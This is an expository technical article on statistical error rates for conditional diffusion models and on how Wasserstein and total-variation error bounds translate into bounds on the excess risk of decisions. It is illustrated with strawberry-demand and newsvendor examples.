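# Statistical guarantees for conditional diffusion models and Wasserstein bounds on excess risk

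## What a conditional diffusion model estimates and how its error is measured

A conditional diffusion model generates random draws of an outcome Y for a given value of a covariate X. The best-known examples turn a written prompt into an image. These models are also used in forecasting, reinforcement learning and the life sciences, where it is useful to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Since about 2024, statisticians have proved bounds on the distance between the learned and true distributions after training on n examples. A smaller body of work uses these bounds to limit the loss from decisions based on the model.

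### The estimation problem

Suppose a shop sells strawberries by the kilogram. Every day it records the weather and the price, which together form the covariate X, and the next day's demand Y. After n days it has n pairs (X, Y). The shop wants to estimate P(·|x), the distribution of Y when X = x, for every x, including combinations of weather and price that have not yet occurred. A conditional distribution estimator is any procedure that turns the n pairs into such an estimate, P̂(·|x). In this example, X has dimension dX = 2 and Y has dimension dY = 1. If a chain of forty shops forecast demand at all its branches jointly, dY would be 40.

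Ordinary regression would return one number, the mean demand. Suppose that on mild days at the usual price, a coach party stops at the shop half the time, and demand is 100 kg if it stops and 20 kg if it does not. The mean is 60 kg, a demand that never occurs. In *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*, Park, Moon and Kim (2026) give outcomes like this, which are inherently random or have several peaks, as the reason to estimate a distribution.

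The difference matters when someone acts on the forecast. Suppose each unsold kilogram costs €1 and each kilogram of unmet demand costs €4. Stocking the mean, 60 kg, leaves the seller either 40 kg over or 40 kg short, at an expected cost of €100. The best choice, 100 kg, has an expected cost of €40. The €60 gap is the excess risk, or regret, of stocking the mean. Hong, Huang and Li (2026) give the general definition in *Contextual Decision Making*. A decision z has cost c(z; x, y) and conditional expected cost h(z; x) = E[c(z; X, Y) | X = x]. The excess risk of a decision rule at x is h of the decision taken minus h of the best decision. The plug-in decision is the one that would be optimal if P̂(·|x) were the true conditional distribution.

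A method can also learn h directly instead of the distribution, which is a narrower target and may need less data. Hong and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that neither is always better. One argument they give for learning the distribution is that teams with different costs and constraints can use the same demand scenarios.

When weather and price vary continuously, no two days share exactly the same x, so the data contain at most one draw from each P(·|x). Estimation is possible only if P(·|x) changes gradually with x, so that days with similar x provide information about each other's distributions. Tang, Lin and Yang (2024) use this framework, called distribution regression, in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation*.

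### How the model works

**Forward noising.** Training begins by spoiling the data. At noise time t the outcome becomes

Y(t) = a(t)·Y + σ(t)·Z,

where Z is standard normal noise, a(t) = e^(−t/2) and σ(t)² = 1 − e^(−t). This is the schedule of Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*. At t = 0.1 the data keep 95% of their size and the noise has standard deviation 0.31. By t = 5 the data have shrunk to 8% and the noise has standard deviation close to 1, so the result is nearly pure noise whatever Y was. The covariate stays clean throughout.

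**The conditional score.** Let p(y, t | x) be the density of Y(t) given X = x. The score is the gradient of log p with respect to y, a vector that points towards values where noised outcomes are denser. In the strawberry example, rescaled so that 20 kg is −1 and 100 kg is +1, suppose the noised value is 0.3 at t = 0.5. If the coach comes half the time, the score there is 0.29, which points mildly upwards. If fine weather raises the coach's probability to 90%, the score at the same point is 1.09. The weather affects the model's output only through such changes in the score.

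**The loss.** Nobody observes the score, so training replaces it with something observable. For each pair (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), the procedure draws noise Z, forms the noised outcome, and fits a function s to the value −Z/σ(t):

Loss(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ E‖ s(a(t)Yᵢ + σ(t)Z, Xᵢ, t) + Z/σ(t) ‖² dt,

with t running from a small t0 to a large T. This is score matching, a regression on the added noise. Tang and colleagues allow a weight that depends on t inside the integral. In the variant that Fu and colleagues study, classifier-free guidance, training also hides the covariate at random half the time, so that one network learns the score with and without it.

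The true conditional score appears nowhere in this loss, and for some time practitioners used it without a proof that it led to the right target. Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models*, supplied one: the loss averaged over the true distribution has the same minimizer as the squared distance to the true conditional score. The reason is a general fact about regression. A least-squares fit returns the average of its target given its inputs, and the average of −Z/σ(t), given the noised outcome and the covariate, is exactly the score. Tweedie's formula, a classical identity which *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) gives for the case without shrinkage or covariates, expresses the same thing through the clean data:

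score = (a(t)·E[Y | Y(t) = y, X = x] − y) / σ(t)².

Knowing the score is therefore the same as knowing the best guess of the clean outcome given the noisy one. In the even-odds example, the best guess for a noised value of 0.3 is 0.53.

With only n pairs, if s may be any function, the loss has an exact minimizer, and a model that uses it only reproduces training points. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this for the case without covariates. With covariates, according to *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), the minimizer may draw on a single training outcome for each observed covariate and is undefined at every other value. For the shop, the model would repeat one past day's demand exactly and have no forecast for new weather. Any guarantee therefore requires a restriction on s, and the theorems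 usually restrict it to a class of neural networks whose size depends on n.

**Sampling in reverse.** A theorem of Anderson's, which Batzolis and colleagues apply to the conditional case, turns the noising process around. To generate one outcome for x, draw y from a standard normal and move t from T down to t0 in small steps of length h, each time replacing y with

y + h·[½y + ŝ(y, x, t)] + √h·Z,

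where ŝ is the fitted score and Z is fresh noise. Repeating the whole run m times gives m scenarios. With the true score, the true starting distribution, vanishing steps and a run carried all the way down to t = 0, the draws would follow P(·|x) exactly. Error enters through the fitted score, the normal start, the finite steps and the halt at t0.

Sampling stops at the early stopping time t0 because the score can grow without limit as t approaches 0, and a network cannot approximate such a function. The sampled outcomes therefore still contain a little noise. In the strawberry example, all the probability sits on two points, and close to either of them the score has typical size 1/σ(t), which is about 10 at t = 0.01 and about 100 at t = 0.0001. A smaller t0 leaves less noise in the samples but makes the score harder to fit.

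### Four distances between distributions

The measured errors of two imperfect models of the shop's demand depend heavily on the choice of distance. Model A predicts the correct values, 20 kg and 100 kg, but assigns them the wrong probabilities, 60% and 40%. Model B has the right probabilities, but both its values are half a kilogram too high.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Model A's probability for the event "demand is 20 kg" is off by 0.1, and no other event has a larger error, so its distance from the true distribution is 0.1. Model B gives probability 0 to the event "demand is exactly 20 or 100 kg", which has true probability 1, so its distance is 1, the maximum.

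The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between true and estimated probability. For Model A it is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020. For Model B it is infinite, because the model assigns probability zero to outcomes that occur. KL is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, but it bounds the total variation distance (TV) through the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). For Model A this gives TV ≤ 0.101, close to the true value of 0.1.

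The Wasserstein distances measure how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares this to turning one pile of dirt into another with the least effort. W1 is the least average distance over all ways of pairing the two distributions, and W2 is the least root mean squared distance. Correcting Model A requires moving a tenth of the probability by 80 kg, so W1 = 0.1 × 80 = 8 kg and W2 = √(0.1 × 80²) ≈ 25.3 kg. Correcting Model B requires moving all of the probability by half a kilogram, so both distances are 0.5 kg.

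| | Model A: wrong odds | Model B: values 0.5 kg too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.020 | infinite |
| W1 | 8 kg | 0.5 kg |
| W2 | 25.3 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Excess risk of the plug-in decision | €0 | €0.50 |

Excess risk, in the last row, is a different kind of quantity because it depends on prices. Under Model A the best stock is still 100 kg, so the wrong odds add no excess risk at these prices, though at other prices they would.

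The W2 distance between two normal distributions has a closed formula, which Panaretos and Zemel (2018) state for any dimension in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*. In one dimension it reduces to W2² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². If demand has mean 100 kg and standard deviation 20 kg, and the model's distribution has mean 103 kg and standard deviation 16 kg, then W2 = √(9 + 16) = 5 kg.

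Any pairing gives an upper bound on W1, so we can bound the error from early stopping by pairing each clean outcome with its own noised version. On the scale from −1 to +1, the error is at most about 0.085, or 3.4 kg, when stopping at t0 = 0.01, and at most about 0.3 kg at t0 = 0.0001. The TV distance is 1 in both cases, because the clean distribution consists of two isolated points and the smooth noised distribution gives those points zero probability.

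W1 has an equivalent description, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein or dual form. Call a function's Lipschitz constant the greatest rate at which it changes as its input moves. Then

The Wasserstein-1 distance W1(P, Q) is the largest absolute difference between the expected value of f(Y) under P and under Q, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

For Model A, the function f(y) = y attains the maximum. The true mean is 60 kg and the model's mean is 52 kg, so W1 is the difference, 8 kg. TV can be written in a similar way, with functions of bounded size instead of bounded slope. Costs in decision problems often have a known maximum slope, such as the €4 per kilogram above, so a bound on W1 gives a bound on excess risk.

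The two families convert in one direction only. On a set of diameter D, where no two points are farther apart than D,

W1 ≤ D · TV.

Gibbs and Su prove the bound by pairing outcomes from two distributions at total variation distance TV so that they coincide except with probability TV, and differ by at most D otherwise. Model A meets the bound with equality, since 8 = 80 × 0.1. The bound requires the diameter D to be finite. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a distribution with probability 1/k at the point k and the rest at zero. Its TV distance to a point mass at zero is 1/k, but W1 stays at 1 as k grows.

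The reverse inequality fails even on a bounded interval. The same work compares the density 1 + sin(2πkx) on [0, 1] with the uniform density. At k = 10, W1 is about 0.016 and TV is about 0.32. As k grows, the ripples get finer and W1 tends to zero, while TV does not change. W1 controls TV only when outcomes lie on a finite grid with a minimum spacing. This matters for high-dimensional data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Tang and colleagues point out that the learned and true distributions then lie on slightly different surfaces, so their TV distance is 1 at every sample size and only a Wasserstein bound is informative.

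The Wasserstein distances satisfy W1 ≤ W2, and W2² ≤ D · W1 on a set of diameter D. If W1 shrinks like n^(−r), the second inequality guarantees only a rate of n^(−r/2) for W2.

### Smoothness, averages and the worst case

Theorems use a smoothness index to describe how gradually a function or distribution changes. In the Hölder definition that Fu and colleagues use, a function with index 1.5 has one bounded derivative, and that derivative changes by at most a constant times the square root of the distance moved. Tang and colleagues use separate indices for the outcome and the covariate, αY and αX. Near any point, a polynomial approximates the conditional density with an error of order (distance in y)^αY + (distance in x)^αX, so a higher index makes nearby data more informative. Park and colleagues measure smoothness in the covariate with W1. They assume that the W1 distance between P(·|x)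 and P(·|x′) is at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^β, with β at most 1. This condition does not require the distribution to have a density. For example, if each extra degree shifts the whole demand distribution up by 2 kg, the condition holds for temperature with β = 1 and constant 2.

Most of the theorems bound a covariate-averaged error, the mean of W1 or TV between P̂(·|X) and P(·|X) over the covariates that occur in the data. Suppose the model is off by 1 kg on ordinary days and by 50 kg on storm days, which are 1% of all days. The averaged error is 1.49 kg, far below the error that affects a manager who orders on the morning of a storm. Park and colleagues also average over the random training sample, whereas Tang and colleagues' bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n over that sample.

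The standard for judging a method is the minimax rate, which is defined for a class of distributions, such as all those with given smoothness indices. Each estimator has a worst-case error over the class, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error among all estimators. The minimax rate is the speed at which this error shrinks as n grows. No method can improve on this rate uniformly over the class.

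### How to read a rate

A rate n^(−r) means that the error is at most C·n^(−r) for a constant C that does not depend on n. Using k times as much data multiplies this bound by k^(−r), so halving the bound takes 2^(1/r) times as much data. For a simple average, r = 1/2, so it takes four times as much.

The classical minimax rate for predicting a mean, which Tang and colleagues recover as a special case, has r = αX/(2αX + dX), where αX is the smoothness and dX is the number of covariates. With two covariates and αX = 2, r is 1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. With ten covariates and αX = 1, r is 1/12, and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much. Raising αX to 10 brings the factor back to eight, so smoothness can offset dimension if the data are that smooth.

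Many theorems also include logarithmic factors, which their statements often omit. An error of √(log n / n) looks like r = 1/2, but halving it from n = 10,000 takes about 4.7 times the data, rather than 4 times. The constant C usually has no stated value and can grow quickly with dimension, so a shop with a thousand days of records can't calculate its error in kilograms from the rate alone.

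## How a Wasserstein error becomes a bound on excess risk

The step from a bound on W1 to a bound on excess risk uses nothing specific to diffusion models, so it applies to any conditional distribution estimator.

### The inequality and its proof

Fix a covariate value x, and write P and P̂ for the true and learned distributions of Y at x. Let h(z) be the expected cost of decision z under P and ĥ(z) its expected cost under P̂. The best decision z* minimizes h, and the plug-in decision ẑ minimizes ĥ. Suppose that the cost is L-Lipschitz in the outcome, so that for every decision, a change of one unit in y changes c(z; x, y) by at most L. Then

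h(ẑ) − h(z*) ≤ 2L · W1(P, P̂).

To prove this, add and subtract the expected costs of both decisions under the learned distribution:

h(ẑ) − h(z*) = [h(ẑ) − ĥ(ẑ)] + [ĥ(ẑ) − ĥ(z*)] + [ĥ(z*) − h(z*)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no decision has a lower expected cost under P̂ than ẑ. The first bracket is the difference between the expected values of c(ẑ; x, ·) under P and P̂. This function is L-Lipschitz in the outcome, so by the dual form of W1 the bracket is at most L·W1. The same bound holds for the third bracket, with z* in place of ẑ, so the sum is at most 2L·W1.

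*Diff2SP* (Sun and Liu, 2026) proves the inequality this way for a diffusion model that generates joint scenarios of wind power, solar power and electricity demand. The paper assumes that outcomes and decisions lie in bounded sets, but the proof needs only finite means and the existence of both minimizers. If ẑ does not exactly minimize ĥ, for instance because the optimizer used finitely many generated scenarios, the middle bracket is at most the gap between ĥ(ẑ) and the minimum of ĥ, and the bound grows by that gap.

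Kuhn and colleagues show that the lowest achievable expected costs under P and under P̂ differ by at most L·W1, which bounds the error in the model's forecast of the optimal cost. The bound on excess risk is 2L·W1 because the model may underestimate the cost of ẑ and overestimate the cost of z* at the same time.

The bound tightens if we compare the two decisions directly. Let g(y) = c(ẑ; x, y) − c(z*; x, y) be the difference between their costs when the outcome is y. The mean of g under P is the excess risk, and its mean under P̂ is at most zero. Therefore

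h(ẑ) − h(z*) ≤ Lip(g) · W1(P, P̂),

where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. It never exceeds 2L and can be much smaller, since any cost that both decisions share cancels. If each unit of demand costs a shop €5 in paperwork whether or not the unit is in stock, for example, the paperwork can raise L but has no effect on g.

All of this concerns one value of x. If the same L holds for every x, averaging both sides gives

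E[excess risk at X] ≤ 2L · E[W1(P(·|X), P̂(·|X))].

The right-hand side contains the covariate-averaged error. If that error shrinks like n^(−r), the average excess risk shrinks at least as fast.

### Ordering stock when demand is normal

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before learning demand. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs €120, each unsold unit costs €90, and demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Expected cost is lowest when the probability that demand falls below the order is 120/(120 + 90) = 4/7. That order is 103.6 units, 0.18 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected cost is about €1,649.

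Now suppose the model has learned the right standard deviation but the wrong mean, 103. A seller who trusts the model orders 106.6 units, at a true expected cost of about €1,667. The excess risk is €18.35, or 1.1% of the optimal cost. The model still forecasts the optimal cost exactly, because that cost depends on the standard deviation and not on the mean.

The W1 distance is 3. Moving every outcome up by 3 units turns one distribution into the other, and no plan can have a smaller average distance because the mean of f(y) = y differs by 3 between the two distributions. The cost changes by at most €120 per unit of demand, so L = 120 and the bound is 2 × 120 × 3 = €720. For the sharper form, g is constant when demand is below 103.6 or above 106.6, and between those values it falls by €210 per unit. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 210, and the bound is 210 × 3 = €630. The two bounds are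 39 and 34 times the actual excess risk.

### Why the linear bound cannot be improved in general

A problem with two possible outcomes shows that a better proof could not lower the constant, despite the gap in that example. Suppose demand is 0 or 1 and each missing or unsold unit costs €1, so L = 1. Demand is 1 with probability 51%, so the best order is 1, at an expected cost of €0.49. A model that puts this probability at 49.9% leads the seller to order 0, at a true expected cost of €0.51. The excess risk is €0.02, W1 is 0.011, and the bound 2L·W1 is €0.022.

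As the learned probability rises towards 50%, W1 falls towards 0.01 while the excess risk stays at €0.02. At exactly 50%, the two orders have the same expected cost under the model, and a seller who orders 0 has an excess risk of exactly 2·W1. The bound therefore cannot hold for every L-Lipschitz cost with a constant smaller than 2L.

### The quadratic bound

With normal demand, a larger shift behaves differently. If the learned mean is off by 6 instead of 3, the excess risk rises from €18 to about €72, roughly four times as much. A quadratic bound of this kind holds for a narrower class of costs. Suppose that the feasible decisions form a convex set and that:

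- the expected cost h is λ-strongly convex, which means that it lies above each of its tangents by at least (λ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact;
- the cost is smooth in the decision, so that it has a gradient ∇c with respect to z;
- this gradient changes by at most K when the outcome moves by one unit.

Let Δ be the distance between ẑ and z*. Strong convexity, applied to the tangent at ẑ, gives

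h(ẑ) − h(z*) ≤ ∇h(ẑ)·(ẑ − z*) − (λ/2)Δ².

Because ẑ minimizes ĥ, a small step from ẑ towards z* cannot lower ĥ, and so ∇ĥ(ẑ)·(ẑ − z*) ≤ 0. Subtracting this term from the right-hand side can only increase it:

h(ẑ) − h(z*) ≤ [∇h(ẑ) − ∇ĥ(ẑ)]·(ẑ − z*) − (λ/2)Δ² ≤ K·W1·Δ − (λ/2)Δ².

For the last step, pair true and learned outcomes as in the definition of W1. Within each pair the gradients differ by at most K times the distance between the outcomes, so their averages differ by at most K·W1. The final expression is largest when Δ = K·W1/λ, which yields

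excess risk ≤ (K²/2λ) · W1².

A second derivation applies when the best decision is in the interior of the feasible set and the gradient changes by at most S per unit of movement in the decision. We first bound Δ by K·W1/λ, then the excess risk by (S/2)Δ². The result, (SK²/2λ²)·W1², is never better than the first bound, because S is at least λ.

For the cost ½z² − zy, which Hong and colleagues use in one of their proofs, the best decision is the mean of Y, and the excess risk is half the squared error in the learned mean. Here λ = K = 1. If the learned distribution is the true one shifted by 3, the excess risk is 4.5, which equals the bound.

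**Why curvature matters.** The problem with demand 0 or 1 satisfies the gradient condition, with K = 2 on the two possible outcomes, but it has no curvature. The expected cost is a straight line that falls by 2 cents as the order rises from 0 to 1. A small error in the learned probability reverses the slope and changes the order from 1 to 0. With curvature, a small error in the slope moves the minimum only slightly, and the loss is smaller still because the cost is nearly flat there.

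The newsvendor with normal demand has the opposite problem. Its expected cost is curved, but the gradient jumps from +90 to −120 as demand passes the order quantity, so no finite K satisfies the gradient condition. A different learned distribution could match the true one except that all the probability between 103.6 and 106.6 sits at 106.6. This moves 5.8% of the probability by 1.5 units on average, so W1 is 0.087. Every order from 103.6 to 106.6 is now optimal under the model. A seller who picks 106.6 again loses €18.35, which equals 210 × W1, so the sharper linear bound is exact. The quadratic growth in the earlier example arose because the error was a shift of the whole curve, and a theorem that bounds only W1 does not rule out other types of error.

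If the decision moves by Δ, strong convexity implies that the excess risk is at least (λ/2)Δ². Together with the linear bound, this gives Δ ≤ 2·√(L·W1/λ), so the decision may move by an amount of order √W1. *Strong Convexity in Stochastic Programs with Deviation Risk Measures* (2018) gives a square-root bound of this kind for a family of two-stage problems. In the example, an error of 0.087 in W1 changed the order by 3 units.

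The quadratic bound is harder to use than the linear one after averaging over covariates, because it then depends on the mean of W1², which may be far larger than the square of the mean of W1. For the model that is off by 50 kg on storm days and by 1 kg otherwise, the square of the mean error is 2.2, but the mean of the squared error is 26. A guarantee that the mean of W1 shrinks at rate n^(−r) therefore does not imply an excess risk of order n^(−2r). If outcomes lie in a set of diameter D, then W1² ≤ D·W1, but this gives only the linear rate n^(−r).

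### Total variation and bounded costs

If every cost lies between 0 and M, the same three-bracket proof works with total variation distance. The expected values of a function whose range has width M differ by at most M·TV between the two distributions, so

excess risk ≤ 2M · TV(P, P̂).

Hong and colleagues allow costs between −M and M, which doubles the range and makes the constant 4M. They also note that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence enters such bounds only through its square root, so a rate of n^(−r) for KL gives a rate of n^(−r/2) for excess risk.

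The sharper and quadratic forms also hold with TV. In the sharper form, the width of the range of g replaces M, and there is no factor of 2. In the newsvendor problem, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to the order is 210 times the probability that demand falls below the order, minus 120. The learned and true derivatives therefore differ by at most 210·TV, which can replace K·W1 in the derivation above.

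The TV distance between the two normal distributions in the example is about 0.060. For the plain bound, we restrict demand and orders to the range from 0 to 200, which excludes less than one millionth of the probability. The largest possible cost is then €24,000. For the quadratic bound, λ is the smallest second derivative of the expected cost between the two orders, about €3.97 per unit squared.

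| Bound on excess risk in the newsvendor example | Value |
|---|---|
| 2M · TV | €2,870 |
| 2L · W1 | €720 |
| Lip(g) · W1 | €630 |
| (range of g) · TV | €38 |
| (210 · TV)² / 2λ | €19.90 |
| Actual excess risk | €18.35 |

The last two bounds are close because they use the distance between the two orders and the density of true demand between them, which a seller would not normally know. A seller who knows only the prices, the largest possible demand and the model's error can use only the first three bounds, the smallest of which is €630.

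The shape of the cost determines which distance is useful. W1 suits costs that rise steadily with the outcome and have no maximum, such as a charge per missing unit. TV suits costs that have a maximum but may jump, such as a fixed penalty for a late delivery. Moving probability a short distance across the deadline can change the expected cost by as much as the full penalty, while W1 barely changes. If the cost rises faster as the outcome grows, as with a charge equal to the square of the shortage, the distance must give extra weight to large outcomes, as W2 does. When data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, TV can stay at 1, and the TV bound is then no better than the trivial one.

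### Origins in stochastic programming

The inequality is much older than diffusion models. Stochastic programming deals with optimization problems that have random inputs, and its stability theory describes how the optimal cost and decision change when the distribution of those inputs changes. Römisch and Schultz (1991), in *Distribution sensitivity in stochastic programming*, treated problems in which a first decision can be corrected later at a cost. They measured the change in distribution with the bounded Lipschitz metric, which resembles the dual form of W1 but also limits the size of the test functions. They bounded the change in optimal cost by a constant times a power of this distance, with an exponent below 1 that depended on the tails of the distributions. In other work from the same period, they used Wasserstein distances and obtained bounds proportional to the distance.

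In *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming*, Rachev and Römisch (2002) give a general method for choosing a distance suited to a decision problem. The natural choice is the largest difference in expected cost over all feasible decisions. Because this is hard to handle, they replace it with a larger distance whose test functions share the analytical properties of the costs. For costs with bounded slope, this gives the first-order Fortet–Mourier metric, which equals W1 (*Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs*, 2026). For two-stage linear problems in which both prices and quantities are random, the slope grows with the outcome, so they use the second-order version.

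*Using Metrics in Stability of Stochastic Programming Problems* (Houda, 2005) gives the simplest result of this type, that optimal costs differ by at most L·W1. Houda also warns that heavy tails can make W1 arbitrarily large even when the two distribution functions are close everywhere, and the bound is then useless.

*Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* (2026) cites Dupačová and Wets (1988) and Römisch (2003) for the principle that a small W1 guarantees a small error in both the optimal cost and the optimal decision. The guarantee for decisions needs a further condition, as the near tie between ordering 0 and 1 shows. Rachev and Römisch explicitly require the expected cost to grow at some minimum rate away from the best decisions, and that rate determines how far the decision can move.

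Hochreiter and Pflug (2006) give the version for excess risk, with its factor of 2, in *Financial scenario generation for stochastic multi-stage decision processes as facility location problems*. They wanted to replace a complicated distribution with a few scenarios, and they used the inequality to argue for choosing scenarios that minimize W1 instead of matching the first four moments, as was common. In their newsvendor example, a missing unit costs 1 and an unsold unit costs 1.3. Four distributions with the same first four moments lead to best orders of −0.32, −0.50, 0 and −1.4, on a scale where mean demand is zero. If the true distribution is the first, which is uniform, and the seller plans with the fourth, the expected cost is about 20% above the optimum.

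## The first conditional guarantee, in total variation distance

The first total variation (TV) bound for conditional diffusion models built on a result for models without covariates. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that, given n draws from a density with smoothness index β on the cube [−1, 1]^dY, a diffusion model with a suitably sized neural network has an expected TV error of order n^(−β/(dY+2β)), up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the minimax rate. Their proof approximates the score with splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) blurred by the diffusion's noise. It assumes that the density lies between two positive constants on the cube and is infinitely smooth in a thin layer along the boundary. They also obtained a faster rate for W1 by modifying score matching.

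In March 2024, Fu and colleagues extended the argument to conditional distributions and replaced the cube with the whole space. They bounded the TV error averaged over covariates and training samples. For a cost between 0 and M, the average excess risk of the plug-in decision is at most 2M times that error.

### Two assumptions and two rates

In both versions of the theorem the covariate lies in the cube [0, 1]^dX. The weaker assumption, a tail condition, is that the density p(y|x) has smoothness index β in y and x jointly, and that for some constants C1 and C2

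p(y|x) ≤ C1 · exp(−C2‖y‖²/2).

The expected TV error is then of order n^(−β/(4(dX+dY+β))), up to logarithmic factors. Fu and colleagues also assume that the KL divergence from p(·|x) to a standard normal is bounded, though this already follows from the tail condition.

The stronger assumption is that the density is a Gaussian factor times a smooth function,

p(y|x) = exp(−C2‖y‖²/2) · f(y, x),

where f has smoothness index β and never falls below a positive constant. The rate improves to n^(−β/(dX+dY+2β)). The table gives the multiple of the data that halves each bound, ignoring logarithms.

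| dX | dY | β | Gaussian factor | Tail condition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 37 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 8.4 million | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The first row could describe the strawberry shop, and the last the chain of forty shops.

The logarithmic factors are large at realistic sample sizes. In the first row, the faster bound has a factor of (log n)^9.5. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the bound would exceed 1, the largest value TV can take, until n reached about 10⁷⁴. Most of that factor comes from the proof's count of how many different functions the network can represent, so actual errors may be far smaller.

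### From network size to score error

Fu and colleagues write the score as the noised density's gradient divided by the density itself, and approximate the numerator and denominator separately. They divide the relevant part of (y, x) space into about N small cubes with sides of order N^(−1/d), where d = dX + dY. In each cube they replace the clean density with a Taylor polynomial, whose error is of order N^(−β/d). They also replace the Gaussian noise kernel with a Taylor polynomial. The product of the two polynomials has an explicit integral, which a ReLU network (one whose units output the larger of zero and their input) can approximate closely. The whole construction takes about N nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors. Noise time is also an input to the network, but it enters only through the very smooth functions a(t) and σ(t), so it does not slow the rate.

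The division causes the difference between the two rates. Under the tail condition the density can be almost zero in places, and dividing by it would greatly magnify small errors. Fu and colleagues therefore keep the denominator from falling below a small floor. This distorts the score, and the mean squared score error at time t is of order N^(−β/d)/σ(t)⁴.

Under the stronger assumption, the noised density is again a Gaussian factor times a function h(y, x, t) that stays away from zero. The score becomes

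−C2·y / (a(t)² + C2·σ(t)²) + ∇h/h.

The first term is known except for C2, and the ratio in the second term needs no floor on its denominator. The mean squared error falls to order N^(−2β/d)/σ(t)².

The powers of σ(t) determine how fast the bound on the score error grows as the early stopping time t0 shrinks. For small t, σ(t)² is close to t. The integral of 1/t from t0 upwards grows like log(1/t0), while the integral of 1/t² grows like 1/t0. The bound therefore grows only logarithmically in 1/t0 under the Gaussian-factor assumption, but in proportion to 1/t0 under the tail condition alone.

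A larger network approximates the score better but has more weights to fit from the same n pairs. Fu and colleagues bound the expected squared score error by twice the best approximation error in the network class plus a term of order N/n, times logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on t0. With the Gaussian factor, the two parts are N^(−2β/d) and N/n, which are equal when N = n^(d/(d+2β)). The squared error is then of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)). For one shop with 10,000 days of data and β = 2, N is about 52 and each part is about 0.005. Under the tail condition alone, setting the two parts equal gives a squared error of order n^(−β/(d+β))/t0.

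All this assumes that training finds the exact minimizer of the loss over the network class, which no one can verify for a real network.

### From score error to total variation

Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes with the same noise and different drifts, turns the score error into a distance between distributions. Its content is visible in a single sampling step. Suppose two samplers stand at the same point y, one with the true score s and the other with the fitted score ŝ. After a step of length h, each lands on a normal draw with variance h, and the two means differ by h·(s − ŝ). The KL divergence between these normals is h‖s − ŝ‖²/2. Summing over the steps, and letting the steps shrink, gives

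KL between the two path distributions = ½ ∫ E‖s − ŝ‖² dt.

The final outcomes cannot differ more than the whole paths do, so the bound on the paths also applies to the outcomes. Because 2·TV² ≤ KL, the TV distance between the sampled outcomes is at most half the square root of the integral. For example, an integrated squared score error of 0.04 gives a TV distance of at most 0.1. Taking the square root halves the exponent, from 2β/(d+2β) to β/(d+2β).

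The expectation is over true noised outcomes, the same distribution on which the training loss measures the error. Applying Girsanov's theorem therefore does not require the network to be accurate in regions that real data do not reach.

Earlier work had also reduced sampling to score estimation. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these results as showing that, if the scores are Lipschitz, a score error of at most ε at every noise level yields a sampler with TV error of roughly ε. Fu and colleagues don't need to assume Lipschitz scores, because they derive everything from the density of the clean data.

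Two errors remain. Sampling starts from a standard normal instead of the true noised distribution, and this error shrinks exponentially in T, so T of order log n is enough. Early stopping adds a TV error of order √t0, again up to logarithms. With the Gaussian factor, t0 can be so small that this term is negligible. Under the tail condition it has to be weighed against a score term of order n^(−β/(2(d+β)))/√t0. The two are equal at t0 = n^(−β/(2(d+β))), where both are n^(−β/(4(d+β))), the stated rate. (The theorem as printed has a stopping time with half this exponent, apparently a misprint.)

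Fu and colleagues state the √t0 term for every β, but it can be too small when β is below 1, because blurring can change a rough density by order t0^(β/2). Correcting the term leaves the faster rate unchanged, since t0 is so small there, but makes the slower rate even slower.

### What the Gaussian factor excludes

Zhu (2026), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models*, uses the same assumption and notes that it implies that, for every x, the density of Y lies between two constant multiples of the Gaussian curve exp(−C2‖y‖²/2). This rules out demand that cannot be negative and any distribution with a gap of zero density between its peaks.

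Ordinary regression with normal errors also violates the assumption. Suppose Y is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation 1. Its density divided by exp(−C2·y²/2) stays between two positive constants for all y only if C2 = 1 and μ(x) = 0. If warm weather shifts the entire demand curve upwards, the assumption fails for every choice of constants, because the tails move with the mean.

The density φ(y)·(1 + ½x·sin y), where φ is the standard normal density and x is in [0, 1], satisfies the assumption. Its mean rises from 0 to 0.30 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its tails stay between 0.5 and 1.5 times φ at every x. The assumption thus allows the covariate to change how probability is distributed under a fixed envelope.

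The tail condition covers the shifting normal if μ is bounded, but the exponent it gives is always below 1/4, however smooth the density is. Neither assumption covers outcomes without a density, such as demand that is exactly zero on many days, or images that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. *Finite-Time Online Sample Complexity for Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) still assumes a full-dimensional density for its TV guarantee, because TV is uninformative on such surfaces.

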